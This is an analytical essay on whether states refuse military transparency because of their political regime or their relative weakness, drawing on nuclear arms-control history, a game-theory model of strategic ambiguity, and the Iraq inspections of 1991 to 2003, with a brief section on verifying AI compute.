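# Whether states resist military transparency because of their regime or because they are weak

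## What states are asked to reveal, and two explanations of why they refuse

Military transparency means giving other states information about one's armed forces or strategic capabilities, either by publishing it or by letting others observe. Governments have bargained over it throughout the nuclear age because an agreement to limit weapons is of little use if nobody can check it. Some states supply a good deal of information, while others refuse to publish figures or to admit foreign inspectors. Scholars and officials usually explain these refusals in one of two ways. According to the weakness explanation, a state that is militarily weaker than a rival gains from secrecy because the rival could exploit what it learned. According to the regime explanation, some political systems depend on controlling information, or lack the institutions that force governments elsewhere to disclose it.

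The two most prominent cases of refusal fit both explanations, so they cannot be used to choose between them. The Soviet Union of the 1950s was a one-party state with a censored press, and it had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States. China today is also a one-party state with fewer nuclear weapons than the United States. In *Nuclear weapon states and the transparency dilemma*, written in the early 2000s, the French defence analyst Camille Grand writes that more democratic societies tend to be more open and that a country that sees itself as weaker than its likely opponents tends to rely more on secrecy, but he does not choose between the two explanations. He describes the Soviet Union and China both as countries that used secrecy for strategic ends and as countries whose centralised administrations resist outside control.

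The answer matters to anyone drafting a proposal for inspections. If states refuse because they are weak, they should become more open as their forces grow, or once the inspectors accept rules that protect them. Neither change will achieve much if states refuse because of their political system.

### What a state can disclose, and by what means

A state can be open about one thing and closed about another, so it helps to separate intentions, totals, locations and technical details.

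Intentions are the easiest to announce. China has said since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons. A research fellow at the China Institute of International Studies argued in Beijing Review (2012) that this pledge makes the number and deployment of China's weapons a minor matter. But Grand calls published doctrine probably the most questionable form of transparency, because a government can change its doctrine or use it to deceive, and outsiders cannot verify it.

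States find it harder to disclose totals, such as how many warheads and missiles they have and how much fissile material they hold (the plutonium and highly enriched uranium from which outsiders can estimate how many warheads a state could build). Even a published total can be disputed. After Britain declared "fewer than 200 operationally available nuclear warheads" in 1998, analysts argued about what "operationally available" covered.

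Locations and technical details are the most sensitive information. Oliker, Stärk and colleagues (2023) point out in *Truth or Dare* that a state that revealed the positions of its mobile launchers or submarines would undermine its ability to strike back after an attack. Yields and ranges stay classified nearly everywhere, partly to keep useful designs from countries that want a bomb. As Oliker and colleagues observe, no nuclear-armed state has chosen full transparency. Comparisons between these states are therefore about how open each one is on particular matters.

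The means of disclosure also differ, chiefly in how much the recipient can verify. When a government publishes information, it picks the facts and the wording. In a data exchange, the parties to a treaty give each other specified figures on a schedule. Under the 1991 START I treaty, for example, the United States and Russia exchanged figures on their missiles and bombers every six months. On-site inspections go further because foreign or international inspectors visit a facility on the state's own territory. The 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, provided for such visits. Grand cautions that any inspection may reveal very little if it is restricted and escorted.

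Opacity is the opposite policy of deliberately withholding such information. Israel, for example, does not acknowledge the nuclear arsenal that other governments assume it has. A gap in the record does not by itself prove opacity. Lost archives and poor early bookkeeping hampered Britain and the United States when they tried to account for their past plutonium production. Opacity is also not always a fault. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) criticised campaigners for assuming that more openness automatically brings more security, when it could sometimes weaken deterrence.

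Outsiders can also observe a state without its consent, using satellites, spies or intercepted signals. This is called unilateral monitoring, and diplomats call the satellite part of it "national technical means". Cooperative monitoring requires the state's consent and includes inspections, agreed overflights, sensors on its territory and exchanges of data. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, used both kinds.

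France's nuclear tests show how much a government's own disclosure can add to outside estimates. Before the French government published its list, a Swedish estimate put the number of tests between 1960 and 1991 at 173, a Soviet estimate at 182 and an American non-governmental estimate at 192. The official figure was 204. Satellites and commercial imagery have improved a great deal since then, so a state that refuses to disclose large objects in the open hides less than it once did, though it can still hide about as much as ever inside buildings. Oliker and colleagues suggest that the growing difficulty of keeping secrets can also persuade a government to publish.

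### Regime type and how to measure it

The regime explanation works through particular institutions, so the labels "democratic" and "authoritarian" are too coarse for it. A free press can publish what a defence ministry wants to keep secret. A legislature that approves the military budget can ask for figures first, and independent courts can enforce a law on access to documents. Private owners of companies expect regular accounts, some of which outsiders can read. Civilian control of the armed forces gets officers used to answering questions. Grand argues that military establishments that never have to explain themselves to elected leaders are likely to be more suspicious of foreigners who ask questions. Regime type here means the condition of these five institutions.

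Their effects sometimes conflict. The American McMahon Act of 1946 put the nuclear programme under civilian control but also prohibited exchanging information on atomic energy with other nations. France has a parliament and a free press, yet Grand groups it with the Soviet Union and China as countries whose strong central administrations make them less likely to accept transparency.

To compare many countries, researchers often use the Liberal Democracy Index from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg. The project draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts and has data from 1789 to 2025. The index runs from 0 to 1. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes its two components. The electoral component covers the quality of elections and freedom of expression, the media and association. The liberal component covers civil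 liberties, the rule of law, and checks by the legislature and courts on the executive. For 2025, France scored 0.80, Britain 0.69, Israel 0.59, the United States 0.57, India 0.26, Russia 0.06 and China 0.04.

V-Dem data also sort countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies. Russia is classed as an electoral autocracy because it holds multiparty elections for the executive, and China as a closed autocracy because it does not. This difference probably matters little for military secrecy. Russia and China score almost the same, 0.15 and 0.14, on the liberal component, which is more closely related to the institutions that produce disclosure.

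The index is still only a proxy. Nord and colleagues do not list civilian control of the armed forces or ownership of the arms industry among its components, so two countries with equal scores could differ in the respects that the regime explanation relies on.

### Three meanings of weakness

Relative weakness means being weaker than a particular rival, and it can take three forms. A state may have fewer weapons than its rival. Its weapons may have lower survivability, meaning they are less able to escape a first strike, so that too few would be left to strike back. Or its technology may be inferior. China has had reason to claim all three. Grand reports that it defended its secrecy by pointing to the small size and lower survivability of its arsenal, and that Chinese officials saw secrecy as compensation for a certain technological backwardness.

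A state that is weak in one of these three senses is often not weak in the others. Britain has a small arsenal, but it is carried on submarines, which are very hard for an attacker to find. A country with several hundred missiles in fixed silos would have more weapons than Britain but might still have more to fear from a surprise attack. What a state would want to hide also depends on how it is weak. A state with few weapons would want to hide how many it has, a state with vulnerable weapons would want to hide where they are, and a state with inferior technology would want to hide how well its weapons perform.

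A state's vulnerability depends as much on its rival's equipment as on its own. American missile defences and precise conventional weapons could threaten a small Chinese force even if China did not change that force. Britain and France also have small forces, but as American allies they do not see these weapons as a danger to their deterrents, so the weakness that matters for them is against Russia.

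### Four combinations of strength and regime

Reducing strength and regime type to two values each gives four combinations. The table measures strength by number of nuclear weapons, because on that measure the United States and Russia clearly belong in the upper row. Oliker and colleagues put their combined share of the world's total at well over 90 per cent.

| | Democratic | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|
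| **Stronger** | United States. Both explanations predict openness. | Russia. The weakness explanation predicts openness, the regime explanation secrecy. |
| **Weaker** | Britain (against Russia). The weakness explanation predicts secrecy, the regime explanation openness. | China (against the United States). Both explanations predict secrecy. |

Both explanations predict American openness and Chinese secrecy, so the evidence for choosing between them has to come largely from the other two cells. An open Britain and a secretive Russia would favour the regime explanation, and the reverse would favour the weakness explanation.

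Neither country fits its cell neatly. Britain has a powerful ally, which may make openness less risky for it than for a weak state on its own, yet in 2021 it announced that it would stop publishing the size of its stockpile. Russia has many warheads but, like China, has worried about American missile defences, so it could fall into the lower row if weakness is measured by survivability. Unless weakness is defined beforehand, a defender of the weakness explanation can always move a country from one row to the other by changing the definition.

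Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and they differ in geography, alliances and history as well as in strength and regime. Following one state whose forces grow while its government stays the same avoids most of those differences. China is the obvious candidate. *China's Nuclear Modernization and the End of Nuclear Opacity* (The Diplomat, 2014) suggested that better forces might remove some of Beijing's incentives for secrecy. But Lee and Lee (2025), in *Implications of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Modernization for the United States*, described the build-up as rapid and deliberately opaque. This counts somewhat against the weakness explanation. However, Lee and Lee project that China will match the United States in the quantity and quality of its nuclear weapons by the early to mid-2030s, so by their estimate it is still the weaker side, and the weakness explanation does not predict openness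 yet.

The United States may provide the converse test, since its regime is changing while its arsenal stays much the same. According to the V-Dem Institute, its score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24 per cent within one year, taking it from 20th to 51st place among 179 nations. If the regime explanation is right, official disclosure should shrink too, though perhaps not at once. Grand notes that democratisation could not suddenly break the habits of fifty years of Soviet nuclear history, and habits of openness may be just as slow to fade.

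Some refusals fit neither explanation. Oliker and colleagues report that Russia concealed a cruise missile, the 9M729, to avoid blame for the collapse of the INF Treaty. They also report that the Biden administration released the size of the American nuclear stockpile in 2021 but withheld it in 2022 because other nuclear-armed states had not done the same. A government may also refuse in order to bargain. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that a side which seems too eager for an agreement invites demands for concessions in other disputes. Or a government may suspect that a proposal is meant to restrict it more tightly than its rivals. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes states using agreements in this way, as when the United States and Britain held Japan to six-tenths of their naval strength between the world wars.

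Nuclear-armed states are least willing to adopt transparency measures when relations are tense. Grand calls this somewhat of a paradox, since that is when the measures would be most useful. A fair test of the two explanations therefore has to compare states, or periods, with similar levels of tension.

### Computing power

The same dispute now bears on artificial intelligence (AI). Compute is the computing power, mainly specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run AI systems. A finished AI system is a set of files that anyone with access can copy in secret, but inspectors can count chips, and large data centres are easy to notice and use a lot of electricity. People who want governments to agree on limits to AI development have therefore proposed compute monitoring, meaning any arrangement that lets outsiders check where AI chips are, how many there are or what they are used for.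 *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers methods ranging from satellite images, which can be taken without permission, to cameras and inspections inside data centres, which require it. Consent could be hardest to obtain where civilian and military computing share a site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that inspections at such sites carry a higher risk of leaking sensitive information, and its listed measures include a ban on placing AI data centres alongside sensitive military facilities.

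## The argument that weaker states need secrecy

The weakness explanation starts from the claim that the same disclosure can harm one rival much more than the other. The Beijing Review article that played down the number of China's weapons also made this case directly. A strong country deters attack by showing its forces, the author argued, but a weaker country that exposes its limited forces becomes even more vulnerable, so it was wrong to hold both to one standard.

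Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A rival could exploit what it learns.
2. The same information does more harm to the weaker side.
3. Secrecy makes the rival more cautious, because it cannot be sure what would follow an attack.
4. For the weaker side, that caution is worth more than the suspicion that secrecy causes.

None of these four claims is about the form of government. If all four are true, an elected government and a dictatorship in the same position have the same reason to refuse transparency.

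### Whether a rival would use the information

The argument applies only if a rival might act on what it learns, and China has grounds to think it faces such a rival. Glaser and Fetter (2016) describe a central choice in American nuclear strategy, whether to preserve and improve the ability to destroy most of China's nuclear force, which strategists call damage limitation. Chinese experts were suspicious of Washington's failure to say whether it accepted that each country is vulnerable to the other. If the United States ever wanted to destroy China's missiles, a list of their locations would help it do so.

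But disclosure does harm only if the rival does not already have the information. In *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), the Chinese nuclear scholar Wu Riqiang wrote that China's missile silos were invisible on Google Earth, but that American reconnaissance satellites might have found them anyway. If they had, China would have lost little by telling Washington where the silos were. A government that will not confirm what its rival already knows must have another reason, such as keeping the information from a third country or its own public.

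### Twenty missiles and two hundred

Some arithmetic shows why a small force has more to lose from revealing where its missiles are. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each missile it has located, and each shot is independent of the others. Its chance of destroying all 20 missiles in a force of that size is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. Against 200 located missiles, the chance is less than one in a billion. An attacker with enough warheads could fire two at each missile, raising its chance of destroying each one to 99 per cent.

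| Force | Chance of destroying every missile, one warhead at each | Two warheads at each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 missiles, all located | 12 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 200 missiles, all located | Less than one in a billion | 13 per cent |
| 20 missiles, 10 of them not located | None | None |

The attacker cannot aim at missiles it has not found, so in this example the 10 hidden ones are certain to survive. If the state with 20 missiles hides 10, its chance of being able to retaliate after a single volley rises from 88 to 100 per cent. The state with 200 would gain practically nothing by hiding 10, because some of its missiles would survive anyway. Weisiger makes a related point about negotiations, writing that monitoring is harder to combine with security when forces are relatively small.

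Twenty missiles is a realistic number because, according to The Diplomat, China had only about that many capable of carrying a nuclear warhead to the continental United States until 2006. They stood in silos and took at least a few hours to fuel. It is less realistic to assume that each shot succeeds or fails independently, since a fault in a guidance system could spoil many shots at once and a timely warning could save many missiles. The percentages therefore show the direction of the effect, not the odds in a real war.

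Publishing the number of missiles a state has does not reveal where they are, but an attacker can use the total to tell when its search is complete. Suppose the attacker has found 20 missiles. If the state has never published a figure, there may be a twenty-first, and one surviving missile could destroy a city. If the state has truthfully declared 20, the attacker knows it has found them all. But if the attacker has found only 12, it knows from the declaration that eight are missing, which ought to discourage an attack. A published total therefore endangers a state if its rival has found nearly all its missiles but protects it otherwise, and a government can seldom be sure how many its rival has found. The risk is smaller for missiles on submarines at sea, because an attacker that cannot find the submarines cannot come close to finding every missile.

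### First-strike uncertainty

Wu's article gives the fullest account of how secrecy produces caution. He borrows the term "first-strike uncertainty" from Devin Hagerty, who applied it to India and Pakistan, and defines it as the probability that a state which strikes first will suffer nuclear retaliation. For the 20 located missiles above, facing one warhead each, that probability is 88 per cent. Cold War strategists aimed for 100 per cent, which they called assured retaliation. Wu lists four ways to reach it: a very large arsenal, very quiet submarines, missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, or mobile missiles that keep moving at random. In 2013 he judged that China had none of these.

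A state in that position has to rely on its rival's doubt. According to Wu, concealment makes some weapons harder to find and lowers the attacker's confidence even where the hiding is imperfect. During the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied forces flew 1,460 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, but no evidence showed that they had destroyed a single launcher. Wu warns against applying this result to China, because American intelligence watches China's missiles far more closely in peacetime than it watched Iraq's.

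Wu contrasts this with the way Washington and Moscow stabilised their rivalry. They gave each other the coordinates and site diagrams of their missile bases and promised not to obstruct each other's satellites. They could do this because each had enough weapons to retaliate even if the other knew where many of them were. In Wu's account, American planners see uncertainty as a danger and want more weapons to guard against it, while Chinese leaders have seen it as useful because it lets them manage with fewer.

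China's experience suggests that a small chance of retaliation is not always enough to deter an attacker, although Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, said that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians. In 1969, five years after its first nuclear test, China faced a Soviet nuclear threat. Liu Chong recounts in *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* that Premier Zhou Enlai told his Soviet counterpart he had heard of a plan to strike China's nuclear bases. Zhou warned that China would fight such a war to the end, but the words Liu quotes include no threat of nuclear retaliation.

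According to Wu, the Soviet Union and the United States began to credit China with some ability to retaliate only after it deployed the longer-range DF-3 missile in the mid-1970s. China's own leaders lacked that confidence until the mid-1980s, about a decade later. Wu argues that outsiders could rarely learn whether a deployed missile worked, so they probably assumed that it did. This is good evidence that secrecy can make a rival cautious, though only once the state has a real capability to conceal.

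In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) later modelled a Soviet strike on China in 1984 and American strikes in 2000 and 2010, and found that Chinese retaliation was far from assured in each case. He infers that China's standard for an effective deterrent is very low. That inference is reasonable, but the model does not show that uncertainty prevented an attack, since the Soviet Union and the United States may not have wanted to attack in those years.

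### Why silence need not look like weakness

The obvious objection is that a rival could treat silence as an admission of weakness, since a state with strong forces would want to show them. Economists call this unravelling. Once everyone with good news announces it, others can infer that those who stay silent have bad news. Concealment has the same problem in the Chinese story of the empty fortress, which the Beijing Review article retells. A commander named Zhuge Liang, facing a much larger army, tricks the enemy into believing that his empty fortress is full of traps. The trick would have failed if the enemy had sent in a scouting party.

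Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, use game theory to show how a state can stay silent despite this reasoning. In their model, the leader of a big power must decide whether to attack a small one. The small power starts without advanced weapons, can pay to try to build them, and then decides whether to admit inspectors who never make mistakes. Its leader may be "normal" or "crazy", which in the model means more likely to do something dangerous with the weapons, such as sharing them with terrorists. The big power's leader may be a dove, a hawk or an opportunist. A dove never wants to attack, a hawk attacks even if the small power has weapons, and an opportunist attacks if the small power is unarmed but not if it has weapons and its leader seems normal. Neither leader knows the other's type.

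Some invented numbers illustrate the model. Suppose the big power's leader has a 30 per cent chance of being a dove, a 50 per cent chance of being an opportunist and a 20 per cent chance of being a hawk. The small power loses 10 if it is attacked while unarmed and 2 if it is attacked while armed. A weapons programme costs 2 and succeeds half the time.

If the big power can see everything, an unarmed small power faces a 70 per cent chance of attack and an expected loss of 7. An armed small power has only hawks to fear, and its expected loss is 0.4. Arming successfully therefore reduces its expected loss by 6.6. An even chance of success is worth 3.3, which is more than the programme costs, so the small power tries to arm.

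Without inspections, the chance of attack is the same whether or not the small power is armed, so weapons help only once a war has begun. They then save the small power 8, and an even chance of saving 8 justifies spending 2 only if the chance of attack is above 50 per cent. A normal leader therefore has less reason to arm than with inspections. When weapons are expensive enough, as they are here, such a leader arms only some of the time, and the chance of attack settles at 50 per cent. A higher chance would lead more small powers to arm, which would deter opportunists, and a lower chance would have the opposite effect. Counting what it spends on weapons, the small power expects to lose 5 with ambiguity and 5.7 with disclosure.

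Doubt therefore replaces some of the weapons the small power would otherwise have built, but it cannot replace them all. An opportunist attacks when *a* > *p*(*c* − *d*), where *a* is the gain from attacking, *p* the probability that the small power is armed, *c* the extra cost of fighting an armed opponent, and *d* the expected harm from leaving an armed one alone. As *p* falls towards zero, every opportunist attacks.

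An armed small power also stays silent in this equilibrium, because showing its weapons might convince the big power that its leader is crazy and provoke the attack it fears. If crazy leaders were not so dangerous, every armed state would show its weapons, and silence would expose the unarmed. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* reaches the same result by giving a country two enemies, one inclined to attack if the country is weak and the other inclined to strike first if it is becoming strong.

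Ambiguity does not always help the small power, even in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Some opportunists risk attacking a state that is armed, when seeing its weapons would have deterred them. Whether these mistakes outweigh the benefit of ambiguity depends on how common each type of leader is. Ambiguity did not protect Iraq. Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but he refused to remove all doubt because he thought the truth would embolden his enemies. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 and found no stockpiles.

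In the model, weak states also have reason to distrust a request for inspections. When the big power's leader can send a message first, the only leaders who demand inspections are opportunists, who would attack if they found the small power unarmed. Doves gain nothing from inspections because they will not attack, regardless of what the inspectors find. The small power always tries to arm when it hears the demand.

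The model has no variable for the form of government, but this could affect the result. The armed state hides its weapons because others are unsure of its leader's motives, and Baliga and Sjöström remark that motives can be especially hard to read in countries without democratic institutions and a free press. A weak democracy might therefore risk less than a weak dictatorship by showing what weapons it has.

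### When a weaker state gains by showing its weapons

The value of secrecy also depends on the weapon. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, write about "clandestine capabilities", which may stop working once an opponent knows of them. A new tank still works after the enemy has heard about it, but a way of jamming the enemy's communications may not. A government has to reveal such a capability to deter anyone with it, but may lose the capability by doing so.

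In *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), Green and Long argue that a government in a long peacetime rivalry should conceal a capability that it could not replace and that the opponent could easily counter. It can readily reveal one that it could replace and that the opponent would be slow to counter. Green and Long found that states are more likely to signal a secret capability under these latter conditions. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States was developing a way to interfere with Soviet command systems. Washington kept quiet because the Soviets could probably have fixed the weakness easily. But in 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, Washington revealed that it could listen to Soviet air defence radio, because the method was not unique and the Soviets would have found it difficult to change their procedures.

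These cases suggest that strong states need secrecy too. In the 1960s the United States, one of the world's strongest military powers, could track Soviet missile submarines. After a spy ring revealed this, the United States needed years to recover part of the ability. But a weak state usually has fewer other capabilities to fall back on than a strong one, so more of its capabilities will be irreplaceable in Green and Long's sense.

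When applied to missiles, the two tests distinguish a weapon's location from its existence. An attacker that learns where a silo is can easily respond by aiming at it, and the owner cannot move the silo. Learning that a new type of missile exists gives the attacker no such easy response. In *Article Review 145*, his review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) similarly writes that a government can show what a weapon can do while withholding the technical data an opponent would need to defeat it.

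North Korea appears to have moved from hiding its weapons to advertising them. Baliga and Sjöström quote a vice foreign minister who warned visiting American scientists that the United States might act against his country if they reported that it already had nuclear weapons. North Korea held its first nuclear test in 2006. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, called Kim Jong Un's nuclear goals and plans "remarkably consistent and transparent". He had announced a series of steps at a party congress and then carried out most of them. Baliga and Sjöström suggest a possible reason for such a change. A state is most exposed to attack when it has completed only some of the steps towards a weapon, and an attack becomes less likely once it has finished.

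The weakness explanation is therefore most convincing when states hide locations and technical flaws, and less convincing when a weak state also hides the existence of weapons that would deter its rival.

### What suspicion costs

Secrecy also makes it easier for outsiders to assume the worst. Around 2011, some analysts claimed that China had as many as 3,000 nuclear weapons. Wu rejected such figures, citing estimates that China had 1.8 tonnes of plutonium and 16 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. At 4 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium per weapon, that is enough for 450 to 640 warheads. Assuming that half the material was held in reserve, he estimated that China had roughly 200 to 300. A contributor to the Hiroshima Report (2013) also ridiculed the high estimates, but defended the secrecy that made them possible as a way to protect a small force.

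In the same collection as Liu, Wu writes that uncertainty about China's arsenal led some foreign scholars to oppose further cuts in their own countries' weapons. Believing that a state has a large arsenal can make a rival hesitate to attack, but it can also lead the rival to build more weapons. Nikita Khrushchev's exaggerated claims about Soviet missiles helped to justify an American build-up. In the missile example, a rival that buys enough extra warheads to fire two at each target raises its chance of destroying all 20 located missiles from 12 per cent to 82 per cent, so the state has to hide its missiles even better.

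A secretive state can benefit from counter-arming if it misleads its competitor into buying the wrong defences. Mahnken observes in *Selective Disclosure* that a government can release just enough information to make a competitor spend money defending against a weapon it only partly understands.

The premise that a rival's caution helps a weak state more than the rival's suspicion harms it is thus the hardest of the four to establish. In a crisis, the rival's hesitation may save the state, but over 20 years the weapons the rival builds out of suspicion may matter more, and none of these authors measures both effects for the same country. However, the weakness explanation concerns why governments refuse transparency, so it requires only that they believe secrecy helps them more than it harms them, even if they are mistaken.

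### When a weak state cannot refuse

Weakness also makes it harder for a state to refuse inspection. After the First World War the Allies threatened to resume fighting unless Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles. The treaty limited the German army to 100,000 men, banned tanks, military aircraft and submarines, and required Germany to admit Allied inspectors and pay their costs. Germany obstructed the inspectors, who worked in the country until early 1927. Iraq also obstructed the United Nations inspections it had to accept after its defeat in 1991.

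Germany at the time was a parliamentary democracy with a lively press, yet its army hid weapons from the inspectors and secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. This supports the weakness explanation, since a democracy that had lost a war behaved much as a dictatorship might have. But the officers responsible largely escaped parliamentary control. In December 1926, a newspaper report and a speech in parliament exposed their dealings with the Soviet Union, as the regime explanation predicts.

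Imposed inspections complicate comparisons between countries. Judged only by whether they admitted inspectors, Germany in the 1920s and Iraq in the 1990s look open, although both did so under duress and hid what they could. Refusal should therefore be most common among states that are weak enough to fear what a rival might learn but still strong enough to keep its inspectors out. A country with a small nuclear arsenal fits this description well, because forcing inspectors on it would risk nuclear retaliation.

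## The argument that closed political systems resist inspection

In the 1920s, the German army could hide its dealings with the Soviet Union from Allied inspectors for longer than it could hide them from German newspapers and members of parliament. Supporters of the regime explanation argue from cases like this that governments that silence questions at home have more left to hide from foreigners than governments that have to answer them.

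Four mechanisms could lead closed political systems to resist inspection, and a country may be subject to one without the others. Rulers may fear that what foreigners learn will reach their opponents at home. Inspectors may discover far more in a closed country than in an open one. A closed country may have no legislature, auditor or court that can force disclosure. Its armed forces may want to hide their failings from their own leaders.

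### Information that reaches domestic opponents

Four things must be true for a ruler to keep inspectors out because of his opponents at home. He must have something to hide that would weaken him if his opponents knew it, such as corruption, quarrels in the army or the routine of his bodyguards. Foreigners who discover it must be willing to publish it or pass it on. His opponents must be able to use it. He must also care more about staying in power than about what the inspection agreement offers his country.

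Some evidence suggests that opponents can use information, but it concerns economic statistics. In *Transparency, Protest, and Autocratic Instability* (2015), the political scientists James Hollyer, Peter Rosendorff and James Vreeland found that autocracies that release more economic data have more mass protests. People join a protest when they expect others to join, and published figures let everyone see at once that others have reason to be angry too. Few people would protest over the number of warheads their government owns, so this mechanism is more plausible for inspections that would expose a ruler's wealth or personal security than for published weapons totals.

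### What inspectors add to what is already public

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) compare two imaginary states. In one, a free press reports on military and political affairs, and civilian firms own the sites that inspectors would visit. In the other, the government controls the press, and the armed forces own the sites and help keep the regime in power. Inspectors who enter the second state may learn about its other weapons, the condition of its economy or dissent among its officers, none of which its newspapers report.

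Suppose a rival would find 100 facts about each state useful. It already knows 80 about the open state and 20 about the closed one, and an inspection reveals half of what it does not know. The rival then learns 10 new facts about the open state and 40 about the closed one. This gives the closed state a reason to resist even if its forces are as strong as the open state's.

The example assumes that all secrets are worth the same and that the press covers what inspectors would see, but neither is always true of a democracy. An open state may have few secrets left, but they are likely to be the ones it guards most closely. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they might show that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which it believed other countries did not know.

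Openness also affects which side asks for inspections. Coe and Vaynman found that American leaders in the Cold War thought their country's openness put them at a disadvantage, because Soviet officials could learn a great deal about the United States without its consent. The Americans therefore favoured cooperative monitoring, which the Soviet Union resisted. American support for inspections may thus have owed as much to self-interest as to democratic principle.

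### Institutions that force disclosure

Most governments would rather not publish embarrassing facts, so openness needs more explanation than secrecy. Legislatures, auditors and courts can force disclosure, but they make a country more transparent to foreigners only if they have a right to military information, can punish a ministry that refuses to supply it, and publish what they learn. A parliamentary committee that hears evidence in secret, for example, gives foreigners no new information.

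Researchers have tested parts of this argument. In *Democracy and Transparency* (2011), Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland found that democracies report more economic and social data to the World Bank than other states do. Democratic institutions may also reveal a government's intentions, because a threat is more believable when an opposition party that could attack it as a bluff supports it instead. Kenneth Schultz tested this idea in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?* (1999) and found that states resist threats from democracies less often than threats from other states.

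In *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999), Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord studied a set of historical crises and found that openness could make a crisis worse. This was because foreign governments faced many conflicting statements from politicians and newspapers, and tended to notice the hostile ones.

None of these studies tested whether democracies admit inspectors, which is a different decision from publishing figures. A legislature can obstruct inspections as well as encourage them, because in many democracies the legislature must approve treaties.

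### Armed forces that hide from their own leaders

A general who has wasted money or let equipment decay has reason to fear outside inspectors, because their findings may reach his superiors. This fear can lead a state to refuse inspections if the armed forces know things that their political leaders do not and those leaders rely on military advice in deciding whether to allow inspections. Both conditions are more likely where no legislature or newspaper investigates the military.

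The Soviet Union of the 1980s seems to have fitted this description. During the INF Treaty talks, its armed forces opposed on-site inspections as a danger to security. According to Coe and Vaynman, citing memoirs and records of the ruling Politburo, Soviet leaders concluded that the military was mainly hiding waste and incompetence. Inspections might embarrass the armed forces but would hardly change the balance of power, and the leaders accepted them.

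They did so while the Soviet Union was still a one-party state, so leaders can overcome this kind of resistance without a change of regime. But the Americans had also narrowed their demands by then, which probably made the decision easier. The mechanism also operates outside dictatorships, since German officers in the 1920s hid things from an elected parliament. It depends more on civilian control of the armed forces than on elections.

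### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

Saddam Hussein is the best-documented case of a ruler who obstructed inspectors to protect himself, because the forces that invaded Iraq in 2003 captured recordings of his meetings. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the United Nations Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. According to the Arms Control Association, Iraq had to declare its programmes in full, and the Council would lift economic sanctions only when it had disarmed. A new United Nations body, UNSCOM, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checked the declarations.

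At first Iraq obstructed the inspectors because it had weapons programmes to hide. For years it concealed most of its work on biological weapons. But it also secretly destroyed many undeclared weapons, along with the evidence that could have proved their destruction. In a 2006 review quoted by Time magazine, the CIA judged that Iraqi leaders had panicked when the inspections were more intrusive than they expected. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a central figure in the weapons programmes, defected in 1995. The CIA concluded that Iraq then adopted a policy of disclosure and better cooperation because it feared what he would reveal.

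That policy did not last, and UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq hid things as well as what it hid. This led the inspectors to the organisations that guarded Saddam. According to the Washington Institute, a think tank, the Special Republican Guard both oversaw the concealment and protected the regime, and attempts to inspect its sites caused standoffs in March and June 1996. That June, UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, and Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, agreed that Iraq would open every facility and UNSCOM would respect Iraq's "legitimate" security concerns. Iraq continued to obstruct visits.

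Coe and Vaynman use research on the captured records to explain why nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to two kinds of site: Special Security Organization buildings and presidential palaces. The Special Security Organization was responsible for concealing Iraq's weapons programmes, so inspectors needed to enter its buildings and question its staff, but it was also responsible for Saddam's personal security. The palaces were numerous and large enough to contain serious weapons work, so inspectors could not ignore them. But Saddam lived in them, and a visitor could learn how his guards protected him.

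Saddam had good reason to worry, because the United States was secretly helping opponents who were trying to overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In the recordings, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

In early 1998 the United Nations Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, obtained an agreement on access in Baghdad, but the Washington Institute reports that it soon broke down. UNSCOM withdrew, and in December the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*, the two governments justified the bombing with an UNSCOM report on Iraqi obstruction, and Iraq then refused to work with UNSCOM again. Inspectors from a new body did not enter Iraq until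 late 2002, a few months before the invasion.

### How Washington read the refusals

Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. Some intelligence analysts pointed out that Saddam might also be protecting his regime, but their view did not prevail. Coe and Vaynman write that the intelligence agencies relied almost entirely on presumption when they concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Iraq was known to be skilled at concealment, so the lack of direct evidence surprised nobody.

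Refusing inspection is strong evidence of guilt only if an innocent government would probably have agreed to it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Iraq has hidden weapons, and that it would refuse 95 per cent of the time if it did. If Iraq would refuse only 20 per cent of the time without hidden weapons, a refusal raises the probability of weapons from 50 to 83 per cent. If it would refuse 80 per cent of the time without them, to protect its ruler, a refusal raises the probability only to 54 per cent. American officials reasoned as if the 20 per cent figure were correct.

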